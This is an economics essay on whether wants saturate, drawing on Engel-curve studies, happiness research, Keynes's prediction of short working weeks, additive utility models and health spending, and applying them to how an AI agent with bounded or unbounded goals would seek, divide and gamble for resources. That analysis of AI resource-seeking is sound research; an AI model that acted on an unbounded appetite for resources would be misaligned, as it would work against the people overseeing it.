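The economist Luigi Pasinetti argued in 1981 that for every good there is a level of spending that no consumer will exceed, however rich. In *Escaping Satiation Dynamics* (2014), Chai and Moneta tested this on 18 categories of British spending in 1974, 1986 and 2001. They used households of two or three people, usually between several hundred and two thousand per category, and estimated the slope of each Engel curve without assuming its shape. They called satiation "weak" if the estimated slope fell to zero at some income, and "strong" if this result held after they allowed for sampling error.

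In 1974 all 18 categories showed at least weak satiation, but only five showed strong satiation: footwear, furniture, audiovisual equipment, domestic services and telephone services. In 2001 beef, soft drinks and footwear showed strong satiation, and four categories showed none. Food as a whole showed only weak satiation in both years. Weak satiation is an easy test to pass, because a curve's estimated slope can easily cross zero by chance at the top end, where there are few households. Many of the curves seem to level off, but only a few can be shown to stop rising.

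In ten of the 18 categories, the level at which spending stopped rising was also higher in 2001 than in 1974, after adjusting for prices. For clothing it nearly quadrupled, while for milk it fell to about a fifth. A well-off family in 1974 had all the telephone service it wanted, but by 2001 firms were selling mobile phones and internet access, and the family wanted those too. Chai and Moneta suspect that this is partly deliberate, because firms have a good reason to invent new products when sales stall. They cite makers of artificial sweeteners, who kept consumers' spending on sweetness growing after people had begun to worry about their weight. But their method can't separate the effect of new products from the effects of changes in relative prices or the distribution of income, so they call the evidence tentative. In *The evolution of Engel curves and its implications for structural change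 theory*, Moneta and Chai (2014) also find that flattening is widespread, but that the curves shift too much to be a safe guide to future demand.

Total spending shows much less sign of levelling off. In the American figures for 2025 it rises from $37,935 a year in the lowest fifth to $159,512 in the highest. Between the fourth fifth and the highest, average spending goes up by about 42 cents for each extra dollar of pre-tax income, not far below the 49 cents between the third and fourth. Taxes and saving take the rest. (A fifth of the population is a broad group, of course, and these averages reveal little about billionaires.)

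Households spread the money they no longer spend on food over a wider range of things. Chai and Moneta's 2012 paper measures how unevenly households divide their budgets among Engel's categories, on a scale from 0 for equal shares to 1 for everything in one category. In 1960 the poorest tenth scored 0.74 and the richest tenth 0.53. By 2000 the poorest tenth had fallen to 0.61, while the richest tenth were still at about 0.54. No single non-food want comes to dominate their budgets as households get richer, roughly as one would expect of an agent working its way down a list of wants.

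### Whether life satisfaction levels off

Several economists have thought that people go on spending long after it has stopped doing them any good. Richard Layard wrote in 2003 that once a country's income exceeds $15,000 per head, its happiness appears to be independent of its income. Others have put the threshold anywhere from $8,000 to $25,000.

Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, looked for such a threshold and found none. Their main data come from Gallup surveys in 155 countries between 2008 and 2012, in which people rated their lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible). Among countries with incomes below $15,000 per head, each doubling of income went with a rise of about 0.17 standard deviations in the average answer, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of answers within a country. Above $15,000, each doubling went with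 a rise of about 0.47, so the relation was, if anything, steeper among rich countries.

They then compared people within 98 countries and found that in 61 of them, satisfaction rose faster with the logarithm of income among households above $15,000 than among those below it. In an American poll of 1,014 people, the share who were "very happy" rose from 35% of those with incomes under $10,000 to 60% of those with incomes of $100,000 to $150,000. Everyone with an income above $500,000 was "very happy", but there were only eight people in that group.

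Other studies have found a threshold. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day emotions stopped improving at about $75,000 a year, although their overall judgement of their lives kept improving above that income. In 2018 Andrew Jebb and colleagues used a very large Gallup sample and put the threshold at about $95,000 for overall judgements and $60,000 to $75,000 for emotions. But in 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no levelling off when he prompted some 33,000 working Americans by phone at random moments and asked how they felt on a continuous scale.

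Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked through the disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In 2023 they reported that happiness levels off as income rises only among the least happy people, roughly the bottom fifth, because money relieves their misery only up to a point. Among happier people, feelings keep improving with income. The 2010 study missed this because it asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Most people well above the poverty line already gave the positive answers, so the plateau it found was mostly a limit of the questionnaire.

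Most of this evidence therefore fits a logarithm, in which every doubling adds about the same amount, but it can't settle whether the true curve has a ceiling. Answers on a ten-rung ladder can't go above ten, so a logarithmic relation with them must break down eventually, whatever people feel. The evidence also compares different people, and the rich differ from the poor in health and much else. Finally, a utility function in the sense used here describes what an agent would choose, and a ladder answer doesn't measure that, since someone at 9 out of 10 may still choose to work weekends.

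### An endless list of wants

Satisfaction and total spending could keep rising because one want never fills up, or because another want always follows each one that does. Foellmi and Zweimüller (2008), in *Structural change, Engel's consumption cycles and Kaldor's facts of economic growth*, built a model of an economy on the second idea. They wanted to explain how particular industries in rich countries can rise and decline all the time while the economy as a whole grows fairly steadily. The economist Nicholas Kaldor had observed this steady growth, along with a stable return on capital and stable shares of income for workers and owners.

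In a simple version, a household has infinitely many wants, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Want i has a weight of 1/√i, so later wants matter less. The first cent spent on a want is worth the most, and the value of each further cent falls linearly until it reaches zero at $3, where the want plateaus. The household always spends its next cent where it is worth most.

At first the household spends everything on the first few wants. As these fill up, the next cent spent on them becomes worth less than the first cent spent on some later want, so the household starts spending on that one too. If N is the last want it has reached, it spends 3 × (1 − √(i/N)) dollars on want i. (This treats the list as a continuum to keep the algebra short.) The amount is close to $3 for the earliest wants and close to nothing for the latest, and the average is exactly $1. A household with a budget of $400 therefore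 buys 400 different goods, and one with $10,000 buys 10,000.

A household with $100 hasn't quite started spending on want number 100. At $121 it spends 27 cents on it, and a 1% rise in the budget raises that by 5%, so the good is a luxury. At $225 a 1% rise in the budget raises spending on the good by exactly 1%. At $400 the household spends $1.50 on it and the good is a necessity. At $10,000 it spends $2.70, and further increases in the budget barely change that. Every good goes from luxury to necessity in the same way, and the industry that makes it first gains workers and later loses them to newer industries. But the overall pattern of spending depends only on how far along the list each good is, so a richer household's budget has the same pattern spread over a longer list, which keeps growth steady.

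The household's total utility in this example is 6√W, so it doubles whenever the budget quadruples. The value of resources has no upper limit, even though the utility from each want levels off. Cramer also tried a square-root utility function on the St Petersburg game.

Households can move on to new wants only if someone makes the goods that satisfy them. In Foellmi and Zweimüller's model, firms decide whether to develop those goods, and the same economy can end up on more than one path. Growth gives firms a reason to innovate, and innovation sustains growth, so a slump in either can last.

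Whether total utility has a ceiling depends on how fast the weights fall. Suppose each want takes one unit of resources to satisfy completely, and the nth want is worth wₙ. With resources for N wants, total utility V is w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N. Every weight is positive, so V always rises with N and the agent is never satiated. If the weights have a finite sum, V never exceeds it; otherwise V grows without limit.

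| Weight of the nth want | Sum of all weights | V after 10 wants | V after 1,000 | V after 1,000,000 | Wants met if each costs a millionth of a unit of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ … | 2 | 1.998 | just under 2 | just under 2 | 20 |
| 1/n² | about 1.645 | 1.550 | 1.644 | 1.645 | 1,000 |
| 1/n | infinite | 2.93 | 7.49 | 14.39 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | infinite | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | no limit |

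These rows produce familiar curves. Halving weights give something very close to the exponential curve, 1/n² gives the hyperbolic one, 1/n the logarithm and equal weights the straight line. A list of wants that each reach a plateau can therefore approximate every curve without a plateau, so inspecting the wants one at a time won't reveal how the agent as a whole behaves. This holds only if the endless list has an infinite total cost, as it does here, because otherwise the agent would reach a plateau.

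A household with enough resources for 1,000 wants meets the first 1,000 in the same order, whichever of the first three lists it has. Its budget and Engel curves would therefore look the same in a survey. The lists lead to different behavior only in what the household would give up or gamble to get further down its list. Household surveys contain little about gambles, but there is a long record of what people give up, since most people give up hours of their time to work for their goods.

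### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that the standard of living in progressive countries would be between four and eight times as high within a century. He divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they feel only if satisfying them lifts them above their neighbours. He thought the relative needs might well be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living. But he expected the absolute needs to be satisfied soon, in the sense that people would rather put their energies into something other than earning money. He suggested that people would still work "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week", mainly because they would feel lost with no work at all.

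In the terms used here, Keynes was predicting an end to priced acquisition. His prediction could come true even if people still wanted more goods, as long as they no longer thought those goods were worth an afternoon's work.

Keynes was right about the growth. American output per person is roughly seven times what it was in 1930, and an average worker could now earn the average 1930 standard of living in about five hours a week. But hours have fallen much less than Keynes expected. Around 1929 American workers worked about 2,300 hours a year, or 44 a week averaged over all 52 weeks. They now work about 1,800, or 35 a week. Germans also started at well over 2,000 hours a year and now work about 1,340, or 26 a week.

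A small calculation shows what this might imply about the shape of V. Suppose each hour of work costs a worker the same amount of utility, and pay per hour rises sevenfold. With a logarithmic V, hours don't change, because an hour buys seven times as much but each unit of it is worth a seventh as much. With a hyperbolic V, a worker already well up the curve divides hours by the square root of seven, from 44 to about 17, which is close to Keynes's figure. An exponential V would reduce hours even further, while the square root from the last example would raise them. The American figures are much closer to the logarithm than to the hyperbolic curve, and the German ones fall somewhere in between, which suggests that Keynes was right about diminishing returns but may have overestimated how quickly they diminish.

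This evidence shouldn't be given too much weight, because many things besides appetite affect working hours. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, argues that inequality is the main reason hours didn't fall as Keynes expected. Average income grew as Keynes predicted, but the income of a typical American family grew much more slowly, so most people never got the abundance that was supposed to shorten their hours. Inequality must be part of the explanation, but I doubt it is all of it, since even a fourfold rise in pay would have cut the hyperbolic worker's week to 22 hours, and well-paid professionals don't generally work short weeks.

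Several contributors to Pecchi and Piga's collection *Revisiting Keynes* offer other explanations for why people work more than Keynes predicted. Gary Becker and Luis Rayo argue that he was misled by the English gentlemen of his day, whose inherited wealth gave them plenty of leisure. Unlike an inheritance, higher wages also increase the income a worker gives up by taking a day off. Other explanations are that many people like their jobs, and that people spend more of their budget on relative needs than Keynes assumed.

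The remaining explanation, new wants, bears most directly on saturation. The historian Jan de Vries, whose work Chai and Moneta discuss, argues that households between 1650 and 1850 chose to work longer and harder than their grandparents because markets had begun to offer things worth buying. Keynes's absolute needs may have been met on schedule while people acquired new wants. Someone content with the food, housing, medicine and entertainment of 1930 could have them today for very little work, but hardly anyone chooses to live that way.

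### An agent with a fixed list

Families that no longer want more milk or sugar still want raises. This is good evidence against expecting an agent to lose interest in resources just because it loses interest in one thing after another.

Household spending is much weaker evidence about an agent with a finite, fixed list of goals, because a household's list changes. The economist Ulrich Witt, whom Chai and Moneta follow here, distinguishes a few inborn needs from others that people acquire by association. Someone who has eaten many good meals with friends off handsome plates may come to enjoy handsome plates for their own sake. Companies also spend a great deal of money encouraging such wants. Chai and Moneta cite Pier Paolo Saviotti and Andreas Pyka's remark that complete satiation would appear only if no new goods entered the economy, which has never happened in a rich country. An AI with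 fifty fixed goals, each with a plateau, would be in the equivalent position, and the record of household spending gives no reason to think that it would keep seeking resources once it had met all fifty.

New inventions would also affect such an agent differently than they affect people. A better way of reaching an old goal would usually reduce the resources the agent needs to satisfy it fully. Among people, inventions often raise the standard. Washing machines made clothes easier to clean, but people came to expect cleaner clothes, so the want took much longer to satisfy. For the AI, a higher standard would be a change of goals, and whether its goals can change this way depends on how its designers built and trained it.

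A list of goals can also have fixed wording but cover an unlimited number of goals. "Keep every garden watered" is a single instruction, and the value of watering each garden levels off, but an agent that can plant more gardens will never finish if it counts the new ones. If it values every garden equally, its utility rises linearly with the number of gardens. If it values each successive garden less, whether its utility has a ceiling depends on the weights, as it does for the household.

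## Dividing a budget among goals that saturate at different speeds

An agent with a fixed list of bounded goals has to decide how much of its budget to spend on each, and the same calculation determines how much it would give up or risk for a larger budget. If some goals saturate much more slowly than others, one of them may end up with nearly the whole budget. The agent would then seem obsessed with that goal to an observer, even if it had almost nothing left to gain.

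### The rule for dividing resources

Suppose the agent adds its goals' utilities together, and each goal's marginal utility falls smoothly as that goal gets more. If one more unit would add 3 to one goal's utility, and one unit less would take 2 from another's, the agent gains by moving a unit from the second goal to the first. Each move lowers the higher marginal utility and raises the lower one, so moving units stops helping when the two are equal. In the best division, all the goals that get anything therefore have the same marginal utility. A goal gets nothing if its first unit would add less than this shared value.

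In symbols, the agent makes u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ) as large as it can while x₁ + … + xₙ = W, and the condition for the goals it spends on is

u₁′(x₁) = u₂′(x₂) = … = λ

where u₁′ is the marginal utility of goal 1, and so on. The common value λ is also the marginal utility of resources, because a tiny extra amount adds the same utility whichever of these goals it goes to. When goods have different prices, the agent equalises marginal utility per dollar instead.

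### One goal takes nearly everything

Suppose a slow goal has utility −1/x₁ and a fast goal has utility −1/(3x₂³), where x₁ and x₂ are the resources each goal gets. Both utilities approach 0 without reaching it. Their negative values don't matter, because only differences in utility affect choices. The marginal utilities are 1/x₁² and 1/x₂⁴. The best split makes these equal, so the fast goal gets the square root of what the slow goal gets (x₂ = √x₁).

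| Resources | Slow goal | Fast goal | Slow goal's share | Marginal utility of resources | Most the agent could still gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 9% | 10,000 | 433 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 1.33 |
| 110 | 100 | 10 | 91% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0103 |
| 10,100 | 10,000 | 100 | 99% | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 in a trillion | 0.000001 |

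A very poor agent spends mostly on the fast goal. As it gets richer, its spending approaches that of an agent with only the slow goal, and it cares less about gaining more resources. With 1,001,000 units, the slow goal is a millionth of a unit of utility short of its ceiling, and the fast goal is short by about a third of a billionth. The agent puts 99.9% of its budget into the slow goal because the fast one is even closer to its ceiling. If each unit of resources required giving up a millionth of a unit of utility, the agent would have stopped acquiring them at about 1,030 units.

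Giving the fast goal more weight only delays the decline in its share of the budget. If it has a million times the weight of the slow goal, it gets about 32 times the square root of the slow goal's resources. The two goals get equal amounts at 1,000 units each, but by the time the slow goal has a million units, the fast goal's share is down to 3%. The long-run split depends on how quickly each goal's marginal utility falls, which a constant weight doesn't change.

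The same thing can happen when a society divides its income among people. In *Representative Consumer's Risk Aversion and Efficient Risk-Sharing Rules*, Hara, Huang and Kuzmics (2006) study an economy that maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, which is the agent's problem with people in place of goals. They describe people by relative risk aversion, the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by 1%. It is 2 for the slow goal above and 4 for the fast one. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, as total consumption grows without limit, the least risk-averse people's share of it tends to 100% and the economy's relative risk aversion tends to theirs. The overall relative risk aversion of the agent in the table also falls, from about 3.7 with 0.11 units to 2.1 with 110 and 2.001 with 1,001,000.

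An experimental study cited by Hara and colleagues found a relative risk aversion of 33 or more in 5% of people, about 7 at the median, and 1.3 or less in another 5%. If those figures are right and never change, the few people with the lowest risk aversion would eventually consume nearly everything in an economy that kept growing. But this describes a limit that an economy or an agent might never come close to.

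### Every goal keeps its share

Exponential goals don't behave like this. If the utility of goal i is −e^(−αᵢxᵢ), its marginal utility is αᵢe^(−αᵢxᵢ), and setting that equal to λ gives

xᵢ = (1/αᵢ) × ln(αᵢ/λ)

As the agent gets richer, λ shrinks and the logarithms for different goals grow by the same amount. Each goal's share of the budget therefore approaches a constant proportional to 1/αᵢ.

For example, let 1/α be 100 for one goal and 300 for another. The goal with 100 gets all of the first 110 units because its marginal utility starts higher. It then gets a quarter of every further unit, and the other goal gets three quarters. The first goal's share is therefore 46% of a budget of 400 units, 27% of 4,000 and 25.2% of 40,000, and it never falls below 25%.

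The number 1/α is the goal's risk tolerance. In general, an agent's risk tolerance is the amount of resources such that losing 1% of that amount raises marginal utility by about 1%. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, gives a more practical interpretation from the decision analyst Ronald Howard. An agent with a risk tolerance of $100 is roughly indifferent to a coin flip to win $100 or lose $50. With an exponential utility function, risk tolerance is the same however rich the agent is.

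Risk tolerances add up across goals. Suppose the agent loses just enough to raise its marginal utility of resources by 1%. The marginal utility of spending on each goal it funds must also rise by 1%, so the agent cuts spending on each by 1% of that goal's risk tolerance. The total loss is 1% of the sum, so the sum is the agent's overall risk tolerance. In the example it is 400, so the agent would be roughly indifferent to a coin flip to win 400 or lose 200, although neither goal alone would justify that bet.

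The economist Robert Wilson proved this for groups of people in *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968). A syndicate is a group that makes a joint decision under uncertainty and shares the payoff, such as investors backing a venture. If its members agree on the probabilities and share the payoff efficiently, the group acts like a single investor whose risk tolerance is the sum of theirs. The problem is harder when members disagree about the probabilities. Amershi and Stoeckenius corrected Wilson's main result for that case in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (1983), showing that contracts giving members fixed fractions are sufficient but not necessary. A single agent avoids this problem because it applies the same beliefs to all its goals.

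The sum can be very large for a company. Smith reports that the executives Howard interviewed usually wanted their firm's risk tolerance to be about a sixth of the book value of its equity. But a shareholder who owns a millionth of the firm and has a personal risk tolerance of $20,000 would want the firm's to be $20 billion. Smith concludes that large companies with diversified shareholders should be much bolder than decision analysts usually recommend.

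A thousand small goals are in the same position as the shareholders. The exponential agent with a single goal and a risk tolerance of 100 stopped acquiring resources at about 920 units when each unit required giving up a millionth of a unit of utility. With a thousand such goals, it stops at about 921,000. The most it would stake on a fair coin flip with an unlimited prize rises from 69 units to about 69,000. It seeks and risks a thousand times as much, so securing its cooperation could take a far larger offer, but its total utility still can't exceed a thousand times the single-goal maximum.

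If one of the thousand goals had a risk tolerance of 100,000 instead of 100, it would get about half of every further unit, however rich the agent became. For one goal's share to approach 100%, its risk tolerance has to grow faster than the others' as it gets more resources. Wilson called this rate of growth "cautiousness", which is confusing because a higher rate makes an agent bolder. The rate is ½ for the slow power-law goal, ¼ for the fast one and 0 for every exponential goal.

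### A goal without a ceiling

We can add a third goal to the two power-law ones. Its utility is a logarithm with a weight of one millionth, 0.000001 × ln(x₃), which has no ceiling.

| Resources | Slow bounded goal | Fast bounded goal | Faint logarithmic goal | Logarithmic goal's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.009% |
| 2,001,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 50% |
| about 10.1 billion | 100 million | 10,000 | 10 billion | 99% |

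An observer of this agent at 110 units would probably not notice the logarithmic goal. At 10.1 billion units, that goal receives nearly all the resources and makes their marginal utility about ten thousand times as high as it would be without it. The claim that one insatiable goal is enough therefore holds for the agent's spending, even when that goal is very weak.

The claim holds much less well for what the agent would give up to get more resources. Even if its resources grew from 10.1 billion units by a factor of 10^50, it would gain only about 0.0001 units of utility. That is about a hundredth of what it could still gain from its two bounded goals when it had 110 units.

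A linear goal with a tiny weight appears more suddenly. If it adds a hundred-millionth of a unit of utility per unit of resources, it gets nothing until the slow goal has 10,000 units and the fast one has 100. After that it gets every additional unit, and the marginal utility of resources stops falling. The agent also becomes indifferent to risk, provided its gambles can't take it below 10,100 units. This is because a linear goal's risk tolerance is infinite, which makes the sum of the goals' risk tolerances infinite too. An agent with 10,000 units would spend nothing on the linear goal, so its spending wouldn't reveal that the goal exists.

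### What a budget can't reveal

Economists have long used sums like these to describe consumers. In *Additive Preferences*, Houthakker (1960) compared two versions. Direct additivity, the version used for the agents here, adds up terms for the amount of each good a household consumes, while indirect additivity adds up terms for how much of each good its whole income could buy. Houthakker derived how demand responds to income and prices under each, and found the direct version more realistic.

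A sum of power-law terms with different exponents is one of the directly additive forms that economists took from this work. The economist James Markusen calls it "constant relative income elasticity". In the two-goal example, spending on the fast goal always rises by half the percentage that spending on the slow goal does. At 110 units, a 1% increase in resources raises spending on the fast goal by 0.52% and on the slow goal by 1.05%. At 1,001,000 units, the increases are 0.50% and 1.00%. The fast goal's share therefore shrinks towards zero, whereas food's share in the Stone-Geary household levelled off at 10%.

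Deaton (1974), in *A Reconsideration of the Empirical Implications of Additive Preferences*, gives Houthakker's full definition, which counts preferences as additive if utility is *any increasing function* of the sum of the utilities from each good. The choice of function never changes which of two divisions is better, so it doesn't affect how the agent divides a guaranteed budget, but it can completely change the agent's appetite for more resources.

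A second agent has the utility function −1/S, where S is the power-law sum. Like the first agent, it splits 110 units into 100 and 10, and 1,001,000 units into a million and a thousand. But its utility rises from about 97 to about a million between those two budgets, and its marginal utility of resources stays close to 1. It would stake all 1,001,000 units on a one-in-a-thousand chance of about a billion. The first agent would never stake everything on a gamble it could lose, because its utility falls without limit as its resources run out. The two agents divide any budget the same way and differ only in what they would give up or gamble for more.

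### Whether people's preferences are additive

Deaton also tested whether shoppers have additive preferences at all. In an additive model, the curve for a good determines how demand for it responds to both income and its own price. If each good is a small part of the budget, the ratio of the two responses must be roughly the same for every good. This is Pigou's law, after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed it in 1910.

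Deaton estimated both responses for 37 kinds of non-durable goods that people in the United Kingdom bought between 1954 and 1970. He found no sign of the proportional relationship, and if anything the pattern ran the other way. Combining the goods into eight broad groups didn't produce it either. When Deaton fitted an additive model to the same data, the estimates implied that people buy less of almost a quarter of the goods as they get richer, and more of those same goods as their prices rise, which is implausible for so many ordinary goods.

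Rail travel shows how this happens. Fares rose faster than other prices, and people travelled less by train even as their incomes grew, presumably because they were sensitive to fares. In an additive model, a good that is very sensitive to price must also be very sensitive to income, so rising incomes should have increased rail travel. The model can fit the decline only if people travel less by train as they get richer, and Pigou's law then implies that higher fares increase rail travel.

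Deaton admits that the first set of estimates came from a crude model, but concludes that additivity is "almost certain to be invalid in practice". This is strong evidence against additivity across goods, but weaker evidence against it across goals. A train ticket and a litre of petrol may both serve the single goal of getting to work, so we shouldn't expect their values to be independent. An agent that values its goals additively could therefore still fail Deaton's test on the goods it buys to pursue them.

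### Spending across whole economies

Hanoch (1975), in *Production and Demand Models with Direct or Indirect Implicit Additivity*, broke the link between income and price responses while still using sums. Utility becomes the number U that makes a sum involving U equal a fixed value, rather than the sum itself. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, use a version called non-homothetic CES to explain why economies move from farming to manufacturing and then to services. CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution, meaning that households respond to relative prices in the same way at every income, and "non-homothetic" means that their budget shares change as they get richer.

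Leaving out the weights on the goods, the condition is

(C₁/U^ε₁)^((σ−1)/σ) + … + (Cₙ/U^εₙ)^((σ−1)/σ) = 1

where Cᵢ is the amount of good i, σ measures how readily households substitute one good for another, and εᵢ sets how fast the amount they need of good i grows with U. Suppose σ is ½, and ε is 2 for food and 4 for services. The condition becomes U²/food + U⁴/services = 1. If both goods cost a dollar a unit, a household with $4 spends half of it on food. With $12,100 it spends $1,100 on food and $11,000 on services, and U is 10.

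Food is now only an eleventh of the budget, but the household still depends on it. If it could never have more than $1,100 worth of food, unlimited free services would raise U to only about 33, the same level it would reach with $1.28 million to spend as it liked. A limit on one good caps U in this way whenever σ is below 1, and economists then call the goods gross complements.

Comin and colleagues estimate σ at about 0.3 for American households between 1999 and 2010. When its total spending rises by 1%, the average household consumes 0.37% more food at home, 0.83% more manufactured goods and 1.20% more services. The underlying parameters are similar for households above and below the median income, so the differences between sectors don't seem to fade as people get richer.

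Data from 39 countries since the late 1940s show the same order, with a σ of about 0.5. A sector stops being a luxury sooner in richer countries. In 2000, a 1% rise in spending raised the consumption of manufactured goods by 1.15% in Tanzania and by 0.95% in the Netherlands. Comin and colleagues attribute at least 73% of the shift between sectors within countries to rising incomes, and the rest to changing prices. The economist Timo Boppart had found that prices and incomes mattered about equally in the United States. Comin and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to Boppart's model, in which households become less responsive to prices as the economy grows.

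If the model economy runs for ever with a fixed number of sectors, usually only one keeps a noticeable share of spending, even though every sector's output keeps growing. This resembles the power-law agent, whose fast-saturating goal received more and more resources but a shrinking share of the budget. Which sector keeps its share also depends on technology, because spending tends to shift towards sectors where productivity grows slowly and prices therefore stay high.

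### Goals that depend on each other

An agent's goals are fully additive only if the value of meeting one doesn't depend on how well the agent has met the others. This is plausible for an agent that wants to preserve a forest and prove theorems, but less so for one that wants to be healthy and to travel, because good health makes travel worth more.

This kind of dependence between goals can undo diminishing returns. Suppose utility is √x₁ × √x₂. With x₂ fixed, the agent needs four times as much x₁ to double its utility, and the same holds for x₂ with x₁ fixed. But an agent that can increase both gives half of its total resources W to each, so its utility is W/2. Each extra unit of resources then adds the same amount of utility, even though each goal has diminishing returns on its own.

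Dependence can also impose a ceiling on utility. The agent with utility −1/S has a nearly linear appetite for resources as long as it can spend freely on both goals. If something holds its fast goal at 10 units, its utility can never exceed 3,000, however much it spends on the slow one. This could happen if extra matter and energy don't help with the fast goal, such as winning a particular person's freely given approval. One more unit for the fast goal would raise the ceiling to nearly 4,000. Once the agent had plenty of other resources, it would give up many of them for that unit.

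## Buying a longer life when other wants are nearly met

Living longer and enjoying life increase each other's value more directly than most goals do. For example, an extra year is worth more to someone who enjoys each year. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Robert Hall and Charles Jones, 2007) uses this to explain why Americans spend a growing share of their income on health care. In its model, a person can enjoy a single year only so much, but more money is always useful because it also buys more years.

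### Better years or more years

Suppose a person has the same income y every year and divides it between consumption c and health care h. Consumption gives u(c) units of utility a year, and health care determines the length of life, f(h). Leaving impatience aside, lifetime utility is the number of years times the utility of each, so the person makes

f(h) × u(c)

as large as possible while c + h = y.

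An extra dollar of health care lengthens life by the fraction f′(h)/f(h), and a dollar less of consumption lowers each year's utility by the fraction u′(c)/u(c). These fractions are equal at the best split between health care and consumption, since otherwise moving a dollar one way or the other would raise the product of length of life and yearly utility.

The elasticity of length of life is the percentage by which life lengthens when health spending rises by 1%, which is h × f′(h)/f(h). The elasticity of yearly utility is likewise c × u′(c)/u(c). Substituting these into the condition gives

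h/c = (elasticity of length of life) / (elasticity of yearly utility)

If 1% more health care lengthens a person's life by 0.2% and 1% more consumption raises their yearly utility by 0.4%, they spend half as much on health care as on consumption.

For example, let yearly utility be u(c) = 1 − 1/c, which approaches 1 but never reaches it, and let length of life be f(h) = h^0.2, in units of 60 years. The elasticity of length of life is always 0.2, while the elasticity of yearly utility is 1/(c − 1), which falls as the person gets richer. The ratio h/c equals the first elasticity divided by the second, so h = 0.2 × c × (c − 1).

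| Consumption | Utility per year | Health spending | Income | Health's share of income | Length of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 17% | 50 years |
| 5 | 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 44% | 79 years |
| 10 | 0.9 | 18 | 28 | 64% | 107 years |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1,980 | 2,080 | 95% | 274 years |

Someone who consumes 10 units could raise their yearly utility by at most 11%, however much more they consumed. But doubling health care lengthens life by 15% at any income.

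If yearly utility were √c, which has no ceiling, its elasticity would always be 0.5 and health would take 29% of income at every income level. With u(c) = ln c, which also has no ceiling, health takes 32% of income when consumption is 10 and 58% when it is 1,000, compared with 64% and 99.5% in the bounded case. So health's share can rise even if yearly utility has no ceiling, but a ceiling makes it rise much faster.

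The constant term in utility matters a lot here, although it usually makes no difference, because it sets how much better life is than death (which counts as zero). If yearly utility were 2 − 1/c, someone with an income of 2.4 would spend 31% of it on health instead of 17%. If yearly utility were negative, a longer life would be worse than a shorter one.

The formula also gives the price a person would put on an extra year, u(c)/u′(c), which is c² − c in the example. The extra year is worth one year's consumption when c is 2 and nine years' consumption when c is 10. A richer person has more money and gains less from spending it on other things, so the value of a year grows about twice as fast as consumption in percentage terms.

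### The American estimates

Hall and Jones measured health spending as a share of private consumption plus government purchases. In the United States, that share rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000, while life expectancy at birth rose from 68.2 to 76.9 years.

To estimate how much the spending had extended life, they assumed that medical progress and extra spending together caused two-thirds of the long-run fall in deaths from causes other than accidents and homicides, and that things like education and cleaner air caused the rest. On this assumption, 1% more health spending improves health status (the inverse of the death rate) by 0.25% to 0.40% among the very young and the middle-aged, but by only about 0.04% among the oldest. Saving the life of one more person in their early forties cost about $160,000 in 1950 and $1.9 million in 2000, both in 2000 dollars.

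They gave yearly utility the same shape as in the example, with a relative risk aversion of 2, which they took from studies of saving, investment and work. They set the constant so that the life of someone aged 35 to 39 was worth $3 million in 2000. Economists infer such values from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If a thousand people each pay $3,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, together they pay $3 million to prevent one expected death.

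The model gives the share of resources that would maximise welfare if spent on health, which needn't be the share Americans will spend. For 2050, this share ranges from 23% to 45% across the model's nine versions, and is above 30% in most of them. This spending raises life expectancy surprisingly little, to about 81 or 82 years.

The result depends heavily on how fast yearly utility levels off. If utility is nearly logarithmic, the best share to spend on health gradually falls, because the returns to health care diminish faster than the returns to consumption. A logarithm fitted the evidence on working hours and life satisfaction fairly well, so a relative risk aversion of 2 is far from certain.

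Other evidence is mixed too. Hall and Jones cite two studies in which the value people put on their lives rose about twice as fast as income, as the model predicts. Within the United States, however, the income elasticity of individuals' health spending appears to be well below 1, which would make health care a necessity. Hall and Jones reply that insurance limits what individuals can choose. As informal evidence, they add that well-paid people in desk jobs seem to exercise more than badly paid ones, even though their time is worth more.

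### What the health share has done since

US health spending barely rose as a share of gross domestic product (GDP) between 2010 and 2024. In *Has the United States Bent the Health Care Cost Curve?*, Cutler and Klarnet (2026) compare health spending with a forecast that government actuaries made in 2010, when the share was 17.2%. Extended to 2024, the forecast implied a share of 21.2%. The latest official figure for 2024 is 18.0%, or $15,474 per person, according to the *Historical* page of the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS).

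Growth has picked up again recently. *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), reports CMS projections that the share will be 18.4% in 2025, 18.7% in 2026 and 20.6% in 2034. For the share to rise from 18.0% in 2024 to 30% in 2050, health spending would have to outgrow the economy by about 2% a year. That is close to the average for 1970 to 2019, but about six times the pace from 2010 to 2024.

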